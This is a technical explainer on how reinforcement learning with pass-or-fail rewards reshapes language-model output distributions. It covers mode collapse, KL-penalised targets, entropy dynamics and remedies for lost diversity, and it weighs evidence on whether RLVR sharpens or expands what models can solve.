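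| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (fails) | 5 (fails) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Filtered model | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Varied candidate | 0.186 | 0.409 | 0.335 | 0.028 | 0.042 | 93% |
| Narrow candidate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 98% |

The varied candidate differs from the filtered model by only 7% of the probability, compared with 54% for the narrow one, but the narrow candidate passes 5 percentage points more often, which raises its reward by 0.05. Its KL divergence from the starting model is 1.22 nats, against 0.44 for the varied one, so its penalty is larger by 0.78β. For any β below about 0.064, including DeepSeekMath's 0.04, the narrow candidate therefore has the higher penalised reward.

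Dymetman then trained a tiny model in which this happens. It generates sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and the verifier passes those whose first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences pass, and the starting model passes about 35% of the time. The trained model generates its third token from the second alone, without access to the first, so its easiest way to pass is to repeat one token. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model gives the other six passing sequences a combined probability of about 49%.

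Minimising forward KL kept the same restricted model varied and much closer to the filtered model, but it passed only 39% of the time, hardly more often than before training. A model that can't represent the target has to give up variety or accuracy, and minimising reverse KL with a small β makes it give up variety.

It is uncertain how far this applies to real networks. Dymetman cites proofs that for some models and quite simple verifiers, no model that generates one token at a time can match the filtered model exactly. Those proofs don't establish how large the mismatch is for a network with billions of parameters. Even when Dymetman gave the tiny model both earlier tokens as input, so that it could represent the filtered model, training at a small β collapsed. Starting instead from a solution trained at a moderate β prevented much of the collapse, so the cause in that case was the path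 training took.

### Updates that favour common answers

The plain policy gradient widens the lead of whichever equally good answer is already more common. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, write the effect on the odds between two outcomes i and j as

rate of change of log(πi/πj) = πi × ai − πj × aj

where a is the advantage. Each gain speeds up the next, and from this feedback they conclude that maximising expected reward makes collapse inevitable, whatever the exploration strategy or regularisation.

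The equation is right, but the conclusion is too strong. The replicator rule maximises the same expected reward without changing the odds between equally good answers, so the collapse comes from the plain softmax gradient, not from the objective. With a KL penalty, the plain gradient settles at the tilted distribution instead. Sinha and colleagues also claim that the early leader can't be overtaken, but in the four-completion example D eventually overtakes B.

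Their grid experiment does show this feedback. A program walks to one of two destinations with equal rewards, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Trained with GRPO, the program reached both early in training but ended up going to the first nearly every time, even with an entropy bonus. An answer that a language model can phrase in many ways might have the same advantage.

Random sampling can start the feedback even when no answer starts with a higher probability. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, gave three correct answers equal probability in a small softmax model and trained it with GRPO. Whichever answer was sampled most often early in training came to dominate. A losing answer is unlikely to recover once its probability is well under 1/K, where K is the number of completions per prompt, because it is then missing from most batches, like D.

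A language model's completions share the same parameters, so training may make all the solutions that use a given method more or less likely together. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) compared the gradients of correct solutions to competition problems. Reinforcing one solution usually helped others that used the same method, but had little effect on solutions that used different methods or made them less likely. They prove that, under certain conditions on learning rate and length, RLVR concentrates on a single strategy. In their longer runs, accuracy also eventually dropped abruptly, including in runs with a KL penalty. Prompting the model with several named methods and balancing progress across them gained up to 13.4 percentage points over the baselines.

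### When a reward lowers entropy

Reinforcing a correct answer doesn't always narrow the distribution. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, worked out the condition for a single token. If the distribution over next tokens has entropy H, slightly raising the logit of a token with probability p lowers the entropy when

p > exp(−H)

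and increases it when p is below that threshold. Lowering the logit has the opposite effect. For a model choosing evenly among n tokens, exp(−H) is 1/n, so the threshold is roughly the share each token would get if the model spread its probability evenly over the options it is seriously considering.

If we treat the four completions as single tokens, the threshold is exp(−0.93), or about 0.39, and only A's probability is above it. Rewarding B therefore increases entropy at first. The plain gradient step in the earlier table, which used the original rewards, raises entropy from 0.93 to about 1.00. Once B's probability passes the threshold, continuing to reward B lowers entropy.

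A full GRPO step also changes the other logits, so the condition is slightly different. Wang and colleagues give each token a score

S = p × (H + log p)

and compare it with the average score over the model's own distribution. Rewarding a token lowers entropy if its score is above that average. Over the model's own samples, the differences from the average cancel out, so to a first approximation entropy has no built-in tendency to fall. It falls when the tokens that earn positive advantages are mostly ones that were already likely. Lochab and colleagues cite earlier work by Cui and colleagues that traces the fall in entropy during training to this kind of correlation.

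Token entropy is only a rough guide to the variety of answers. A model can spread probability over many wordings of the next sentence while always using the same method, so keeping token entropy high may preserve only variety in wording.

### Which explanation fits?

Each explanation implies that different answers disappear, so a developer could test them by drawing correct completions from the starting model and computing log(πθ/π0) for each after training. With a pass-or-fail reward, the tilted distribution would give all of them the same value. If the values rise with the starting probability, the updates have favoured common answers. A network that can't represent the target might instead favour answers that are easy to produce reliably, as 000 was, even if they started out rarer.

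Repeating runs with different random seeds would also help, because a narrow target should lead them to the same answer, whereas sampling noise should lead them to different ones. Kruszewski and colleagues propose a test that changes the training path, starting with a mode-covering divergence and moving gradually to a mode-seeking one. If the final model keeps more variety than one trained on the mode-seeking divergence throughout, the path matters. If not, the loss of variety comes from limits on what the network can represent. They haven't run this test. Dymetman's restart from a moderate β is a small version of it, and there the path did matter.

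In their Lean experiments, one GRPO run had a penalty of β = 0.1, which multiplies the target odds of passing by about 22,000. For a theorem that the starting model proved 1% of the time, the target pass rate is 99.6%. The trained model improved on fewer theorems than the unpenalised one and kept more of its coverage. These were held-out theorems, so the target doesn't strictly apply to them, but the model seems to have been far short of the target after 200 steps. This makes the updates a more convincing explanation than the target for the loss of variety under pass-or-fail rewards. With a reward model and a small β, the narrow target would be enough to explain the loss.

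### Writing the target down first

A developer can specify a target distribution and train the model towards it, instead of choosing a reward and accepting whatever distribution follows. Both Dymetman and Kruszewski et al. trace this approach for language models to Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman's *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2021). For a yes-or-no requirement, that paper used the filtered model p* as its target.

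They trained towards the target distribution p* by minimising forward KL. The method samples completions from the current model πθ and weights each one by p*(y)/πθ(y) − 1 instead of an advantage. If the four-completion model has collapsed to 95% B, 4% C, 0.5% D and 0.5% A, where A fails, the weights are −0.21 for B, 4.6 for C, 4.0 for D and −1 for A. Ordinary pass-or-fail training would give B the same reward as C and D, but this update makes B less likely until B, C and D return to their starting odds.

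Kruszewski and colleagues generalise this with a setting α between 0 and 1. The weight becomes

( p*(y)/πθ(y) )^(1−α) − 1

which they cap at 10 for stability. At α = 0 this is the forward-KL method. At α = 0.999 the weights for B, C and D are all within 0.002 of zero while A's is still −1, so the method is nearly ordinary reinforcement learning. The calculation needs the starting model's pass rate on each problem, which they estimate from the samples they have already drawn for training.

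Kruszewski and colleagues trained on about 10,000 Lean problems and tested on 200 others. Low settings such as α = 0.25 gave the highest pass@256 of any method they tried, and a pass@1 well above the starting model's but below GRPO's. At α = 0.995 and above, pass@1 matched the reinforcement learning baselines, usually with better coverage. The loss in accuracy therefore depends on α, and a developer who wants one good proof would choose a higher value than one who wants 256 varied attempts. They tested only one model on one kind of task. Without the cap, training was unstable at an α of about 0.5 or below.

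Li and colleagues' method, DMPO, gives each completion in a sampled group a target probability within that group proportional to exp(r/α), where α is now a temperature. A squared-error term added to the GRPO loss pulls the model's probabilities towards these targets. On text versions of hard optimisation problems, such as finding short routes, average solution quality relative to a near-optimal baseline rose from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9% with DMPO. They also report a 2.0% rise in mathematics accuracy. But these scores measure answer quality and reflect variety only indirectly.

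I would expect DMPO to have a limited effect on the true odds between long answers, because it compares average log-probabilities per token.

If one 1,000-token completion is exp(100) times as likely as another of the same length, the two differ by only 0.1 on that measure, so the added term treats them as almost equally likely.

### Spreading probability evenly

The filtered model keeps the starting model's preferences, including its neglect of D. Other remedies aim for an even spread over correct answers.

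Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the share of the group that gave the same answer. If 12 of 16 completions give answer B, 3 give C and 1 gives D, all correct with a reward of 1, the scaled rewards are 1.33, 5.33 and 16. The average across the 16 completions is 3, so B now has a negative advantage. (In practice they limit the scaling for very rare answers.) The target makes each answer's probability proportional to its original reward. Pass-or-fail rewards therefore give an even split among the correct answers, but graded rewards lower the average reward below the maximum. For the original rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2, the target produces D only half the time and has an average reward of 1.5, when 2 is possible.

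They tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose puzzles each have several valid answers that a program can list in full. The table shows the share of valid answers each trained model found.

| Task | GRPO | Inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D reconstruction | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

Sinha and colleagues say that performance matches or exceeds the baselines, but these figures don't show how many samples were invalid, so any loss of accuracy is hard to judge. The method also works only when some answers repeat. If all 16 completions are different proofs, each has a share of 1/16, every reward grows by the same factor, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the increase.

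Lochab and colleagues keep GRPO's total push on correct completions but give more of it to those the model finds less likely. They trained three models on competition mathematics and averaged the results over five benchmarks:

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, uniform target | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, uniform target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
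| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

Only the smallest model lost a noticeable amount of single-attempt accuracy (pass@1), about 2 points. Rewarding pass@k directly, one of the alternatives tested, lowered pass@1 by 4.7 to 6.7 points and gave smaller gains at 64 samples.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward so that the tilted distribution itself spreads probability evenly across good completions. They pick a common good completion z as an anchor and give every other good completion y a bonus of β log(π0(z)/π0(y)). In the pass-or-fail example at β = 0.25, the rewards become 1 for B, 1.30 for C and 1.85 for D, and each has a 33% probability under the target. The project's web page reports more variety with no loss of quality, in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

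Lochab and colleagues defend the even split as the safest choice if some correct answers might stop working. If any one of B, C and D became unusable, a model that splits its probability evenly would still succeed 67% of the time, while the filtered model could fall to 25%. That argument suits a short list of distinct answers, but an even split would be a strange goal for whole texts. Far more long, rambling proofs pass than short ones, so a model that gave every passing proof the same probability would almost always produce a rambling one.

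## Can reweighting produce anything the starting model could not?

A softmax gives every token some probability, so a language model gives some probability to every text short enough for it to write. Reinforcement learning can therefore never produce a completion that was strictly impossible before. The same is true of supervised fine-tuning on a chemistry textbook, and even of training that starts from random weights, so the claim that reinforcement learning "only reweights" is correct in this sense but almost uninformative.

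Reweighting doesn't imply a ceiling on what the model can solve either. The filtered model solves every problem for which a passing completion exists. Suppose the prompt is an unsolved conjecture and the verifier is a program that checks proofs. If some valid proof fits within the length limit, the filtered model writes one every time. But the starting model might need 10¹⁰⁰ attempts to produce a valid proof, and training can only reinforce completions that it samples.

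The useful question is what the starting model can produce in a feasible number of attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) calls this effective full-solution support and notes that it depends on the model, the sampling settings and the budget. A shorter name is "practical support".

### Rare successes and rare tokens

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that a group of 16 completions contains a success is 1 − 0.9999¹⁶, or about 0.16%. Otherwise the whole group fails and gives no gradient. But a run that sampled one group for each of 10,000 such problems would collect about 16 successes, and because the parameters are shared, each success could make the model more likely to solve the other problems. If the success rate were one in a million, the same run would probably find none. Practical support therefore depends on the size of the run, and a developer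 can't determine it from a single problem.

Suppose a solution depends on thirty token choices, and the starting model makes each one correctly with probability 0.1. It gets all thirty right once in 10³⁰ attempts, so nobody would ever sample the solution from it. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the model gets all thirty right 4% of the time, which makes the solution 9³⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, times as likely. Training could reach this point through easier problems. The starting model solves a problem that needs only three of the thirty choices once in 1,000 attempts, which is often enough for an ordinary run to sample a success.

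If the model could already solve the problem occasionally, even a perfect reweighting of that prompt's completions couldn't cause a jump of that size. The filtered model makes each passing completion 1/p times as likely, where p is the starting pass rate, so the factor is 100 for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time. A much larger rise has to come from what the model learned on other prompts, or from one solution gaining probability at the expense of the others.

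### The evidence for sharpening

Researchers say that training sharpens a model if it raises pass@1 while pass@k at large k stays flat or falls, and expands the model if it raises both.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B, with versions that other researchers had trained by RLVR on school and competition mathematics. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples. On one benchmark, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Coding models and a model that reads images showed the same pattern.

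In their own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. The choice among the six algorithms they tried made little difference, and with each one the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. The base model could therefore find many correct answers in 256 attempts that the trained model did not reliably produce in one.

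Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The trained model beat its base model at every k they plotted. This control shows that the test can detect an expansion when one has happened.

Their claim that the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model rests partly on perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For two competition problems, they found that the trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, much like the base model's own most typical answers. But because perplexity averages over all tokens, it can miss a few decisive changes. In a 3,000-token answer, the thirty rare choices from the example raise perplexity by only about 2%, although they make the answer 4 × 10²⁸ times less likely than one that takes the common option each time.

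In a smaller experiment, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*) tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They took the 29 problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely token, but that the trained model got right, and sampled the base model 64 times on each.

| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
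|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems the base model solved | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model could already solve all 29 problems. They were easy for it, with nearly one in four attempts succeeding, so the experiment provides little evidence about problems at the limit of what a model can do.

Du and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features people can interpret, to examine a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Early training mainly strengthened features for formatting, such as step breaks and the wrapper around the final answer. Manually adding those features to the base model raised its score under strict marking from 5.0% to 19.2%, about as high as the trained model's 17.5%. Under lenient marking, which ignored format, the score changed much less. After 2,000 more training steps, however, the lenient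 score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which formatting can't explain.

### Sharpening with no reward at all

If training only sharpens the base model, then it should be possible to sharpen the base model directly and get the same benefit. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole completion to a power α and rescales:

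π(y) ∝ π0(y)^α

They used α = 4, which gives a tilted distribution with an unusual reward. If r(y) = log π0(y) and β = 1/3, then π0 exp(r/β) = π0⁴. The method therefore rewards a completion for being likely under π0 and uses no verifier.

Lowering the sampling temperature is a cruder version of sampling from the power distribution, because it sharpens each token's distribution separately, without accounting for where each token leads. Suppose one opening has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a single continuation, while another has 0.6 and leads to three equally likely ones. With α = 2, the power distribution squares the probability of each full sequence, so the first opening gets a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the second gets 3 × 0.2² = 0.12. This gives the first opening a probability of 57%. The matching low temperature squares 0.4 and 0.6 directly, which gives the first opening 31%.

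Sampling exactly from this distribution is impractical, so Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It generates a draft, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on how likely each version is. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this took nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% reached with GRPO. On HumanEval, a programming test, the sampler scored 57.3%, while the GRPO model, trained only on mathematics, scored 53.7%. The sampler also kept the base model's coverage at large k.

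These results show that the base model was better at mathematics than its ordinary samples suggested. But low-temperature sampling alone reached 69.0% on MATH500, so the elaborate part of the method added less than 6 points. The method also depends on the likely answers being right. In the four-completion example, α = 4 gives 94% of the probability to A, the worthless completion, because A was the most likely to begin with. This probably happens more often on hard problems.

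### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied the same test to power sampling and several other explanations. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, after removing duplicates of their 2022 and 2023 test questions. They tested the model on 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, with 16 attempts at each and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%.

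Power sampling recovered essentially none of this. On the 2024 problems, it scored 9.58%, compared with 10.00% for ordinary sampling and 16.67% for always taking the most likely token. On the 2025 problems it did better than ordinary sampling, 13.75% against 9.58%, but always taking the most likely token did about as well. On MATH500 it did help, though it recovered only 18% to 27% of the training gain across three pairs of models. (Karan and Du reported much larger gains, but their ordinary samples came without the reduced temperature of 0.6 that Zhang and colleagues used as their baseline.)

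Then they built a hybrid of the base and trained models. At each position, the software compares the two models' most likely next tokens, given the text so far. If they match, it samples the next token from the base model as usual. If they differ, it inserts the trained model's most likely token. They differed for about 4% of all tokens, and the base model generated the rest.

| Source of the text | Pass@1 | Share of the training gain |
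|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.74% | 51% |
| Hybrid, with the trained model's top token at disagreements | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 100% |

The 90.5% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%. The hybrid recovered nearly as much for a Llama model and a larger Qwen model on MATH500.

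A third of the gain came from the word "Alright", which opened every response from both the trained model and the hybrid. It presumably steers the base model towards text in which somebody works through a problem carefully. The tokens borrowed later added 5.2 points. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of these later tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and very few were the pauses, such as "Wait", that people associate with trained reasoning models. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" by a fixed rule cut its accuracy to 4.48%.

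Simple sharpening can't account for these results. It predicts that the base model would do as well as the trained one if it always picked its own top token. Wherever the two models disagree, the base model ranks the trained model's top token below its own, so lowering the temperature would make the base model less likely to pick it. Using the base model's top token at those positions added only 1.5 points to the effect of the opening. The remainder depended on which token was chosen, and the trained model learned that choice from training on the reward.

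The experiment is much weaker evidence against the broader view that training reweights. Reweighting can promote any completion that earns reward, including one the starting model ranked second or fourth, and many of the borrowed tokens may have been second choices that the starting model rated almost as likely as its first. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't establish that training created lines of reasoning unavailable to the base model. The borrowed 4% is also a substantial number of tokens. The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the length of the base model's, so each contained roughly 250 borrowed ones.

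Power sampling may also have failed because the sampler broke down on long answers. On AIME, 22.4% of its responses had no final answer, compared with 12.2% under ordinary sampling. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) avoided the sampler by fine-tuning a base model to match the power distribution directly. This came much closer to the target, but the gains were noisy and appeared only for certain models and tasks. So the failure seems to be at least partly due to the target itself.

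With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems, the trained model 61.4% and the hybrid 67.5%. The first two figures repeat the crossover that Yue and colleagues found. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. Randomly choosing one of the two models to write each whole answer gave no such benefit. Some of what the trained model learned is therefore useful on problems that it no longer solves by itself, probably because its outputs have become less varied.

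### The evidence for expansion

In their ProRL project (2025), Liu and colleagues made an early and much-cited claim that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the expansion appeared on tasks where the starting model did badly, specifically puzzles of letters laid out in two dimensions. Such runs usually mix many kinds of problem, which makes it hard to tell where a new ability came from.

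*RL Grokking Recipe* therefore used a single family of puzzles, Manufactoria-HAS. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of them, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in several stages on 742 puzzles, it scored 100% on the family. In practice, the training gave the model a new ability, although a narrow one, because the puzzles are all similar.

Search agents provide evidence from longer tasks. In *KARL* (2026), Databricks trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, to answer questions by repeatedly searching a collection of documents. One version was trained to write biomedical reports over three rounds. Its best score in two attempts was higher than the starting model's best in sixteen, and each round raised scores at every number of attempts. Another version was trained to identify a person or thing from a list of clues. Of the questions that the starting model had failed all sixteen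 times, the trained version solved 37.2% at least once, and no question went from always solved to never solved. Databricks had removed the always-failed questions from training, so the improvement on them must have come from training on other questions.

Sixteen attempts is a small number, however. A model that solves a question 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing sixteen times in a row, so many of the "unsolved" questions were probably just difficult. A separate test in the same work gives better evidence of what the agent learned. When a search grows too long, the agent has to summarise its notes and carry on. Having the trained model write the summaries, while the untrained model still did the searching, raised the score from 0.44 to 0.54.

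Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied reinforcement learning much earlier than usual, to copies of a 1-billion-parameter model saved during pretraining on 50 billion tokens. In a copy that had seen only 4 billion tokens, it raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 also rose substantially. When they first fine-tuned a copy on written solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that the sharpening in earlier studies comes from the supervised fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning by itself expands what the model can do.

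That conclusion doesn't fit the results of Yue and colleagues, whose mathematics models also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and still lost coverage. Differences in sampling budget may explain part of the conflict, since many crossovers happen beyond k = 32. The starting models also differ greatly. A model that has seen 4 billion tokens still has much to learn about school arithmetic, whereas Qwen2.5's pretraining was thousands of times longer and included plenty of worked mathematics. Bansal and colleagues found weaker gains on harder problems, where adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining increased the benefit of reinforcement learning more than quadrupling the model's size did.

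In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) obtained the largest gains at 256 attempts, using five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they sampled the current model 256 times per problem to find the limit of what it could solve, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems around that limit, and then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed a test problem in all 256 attempts, the trained models solved 226.

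Sampling the base model again would also have solved a few of those 226 problems, because a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average has a 37% chance of missing it in any given set of 256. But chance would also move problems from solved to unsolved, and the published totals imply that only 38 went that way, so the expansion is probably real.

This may not count as reweighting, because the teacher's solutions put new information into the model, much as DeepSeek-R1's solutions did for the distilled model that Yue and colleagues tested. The teacher supplied only 20 solutions per round, and the rest of the training was reinforcement learning, but the experiment doesn't show what a reward can achieve alone. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues report a pass@1 of 20.3% for Qwen3-8B on MATH500, while Zhang and colleagues measured 76% for that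 model's base version. Many answers may have been cut off at the length limit or written in a form that the marking software didn't recognise. If so, part of the gain could come from learning to finish answers and format them correctly.

### How far to trust pass@k

Most of this debate relies on pass@k, a statistic that lucky guesses inflate. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 256 times per problem would score 23% at pass@256. Language models guess better than that. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the base model averaged 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts, compared with 8.0 for the trained model, so the base model had more chances to be right by accident.

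Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning on the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the base models' lead, although six problems is very few. It is less of a concern in their coding results, because passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible.

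A measured limit depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. Both teams drew tokens at a temperature of 0.6 and kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the temperature changes these to about 0.975 and 0.025, and the cut-off then removes the second token. Under these settings, the solution with thirty rare choices has a probability of zero and would never be sampled, however large k is.

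The same result can be read as expansion or as sharpening. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026), training raised pass@1 from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bansal and colleagues would call that expansion. Bangera and Gupta call it sharpening, because they think a base model that already solves 94.5% of the problems must have had the knowledge. In support, they report that simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity detected reasoning errors about equally well before, during and after training. That is some evidence that the model's grasp of errors didn't change, but the rise at k = 256 can't show that the knowledge was already there.

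An average over problems can also hide gains on some problems and losses on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. A fair number of the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while a growing number of others stopped being solvable. Pass@256 can therefore stay flat while a model learns to solve new problems and loses the ability to solve an equal number of old ones.

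Finally, nearly all of these experiments used open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and most trained them on mathematics for a few hundred steps. The companies with the strongest models don't publish comparable curves. A short run on a 7-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about a run a thousand times larger, particularly since rarer successes turn up in a larger run.

### What decides the outcome

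Qu ran the cleanest test of what reinforcement learning needs from the starting model. The task used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. In that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations, with at least one of each. Qu first gave three small models different amounts of supervised practice, then trained them all with the same GRPO procedure, which rewarded only a fully correct sequence. The table gives pass@1 on 150 new problems for models that had learned each operation separately.

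| Model | Worked examples of combinations | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% | 97.9% |

All of these models could perform each operation almost perfectly. Without examples of combinations, the Qwen model never produced a complete solution, so there was nothing to reinforce and it learned nothing. Gemma also had no successes beforehand in 64 attempts at each of the 150 problems, yet it improved a great deal. Qu found that Gemma had solved six out of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough for it to learn from.

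The middle row for Qwen shows an expansion by the usual measure, since pass@64 also rose, from 18.0% to 48.2%. In the row with 300 examples, pass@64 was already 89.3%, so most of the improvement was at pass@1 and looks like sharpening. The two runs used the same algorithm and task and differed only in their starting point. This helps explain much of the disagreement over real models. Yue and colleagues tested well-prepared base models on familiar kinds of mathematics, while *RL Grokking Recipe* used puzzles the starting model couldn't do at all. However, Qu's models were tiny and the task was artificial, and real problems rarely split into two known operations.

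The choice of training problems also affects coverage. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* reports that pass@256 rose above the base model's when updates were restricted to problems with no successes in eight attempts. Such problems still yield an occasional success when they are sampled again during training. Updates on problems that the model already solved fairly often could lower pass@256, sometimes by a lot. A developer who keeps training on easy problems because they provide a steady signal may be raising pass@1 while reducing coverage.

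*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that ordinary GRPO risks losing the ability to solve problems that the base model solves only through repeated sampling, presumably because most groups of sampled answers contain none of the rare correct ones. Its remedy keeps the model close to the base distribution on those problems and lets it sharpen on the others. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that models do learn to solve some hard problems but forget easier ones in the process. On unfamiliar tasks they forget little, so pass@k can rise. In the areas where a model has trained most heavily, which are usually the areas researchers test, the losses hide the gains.
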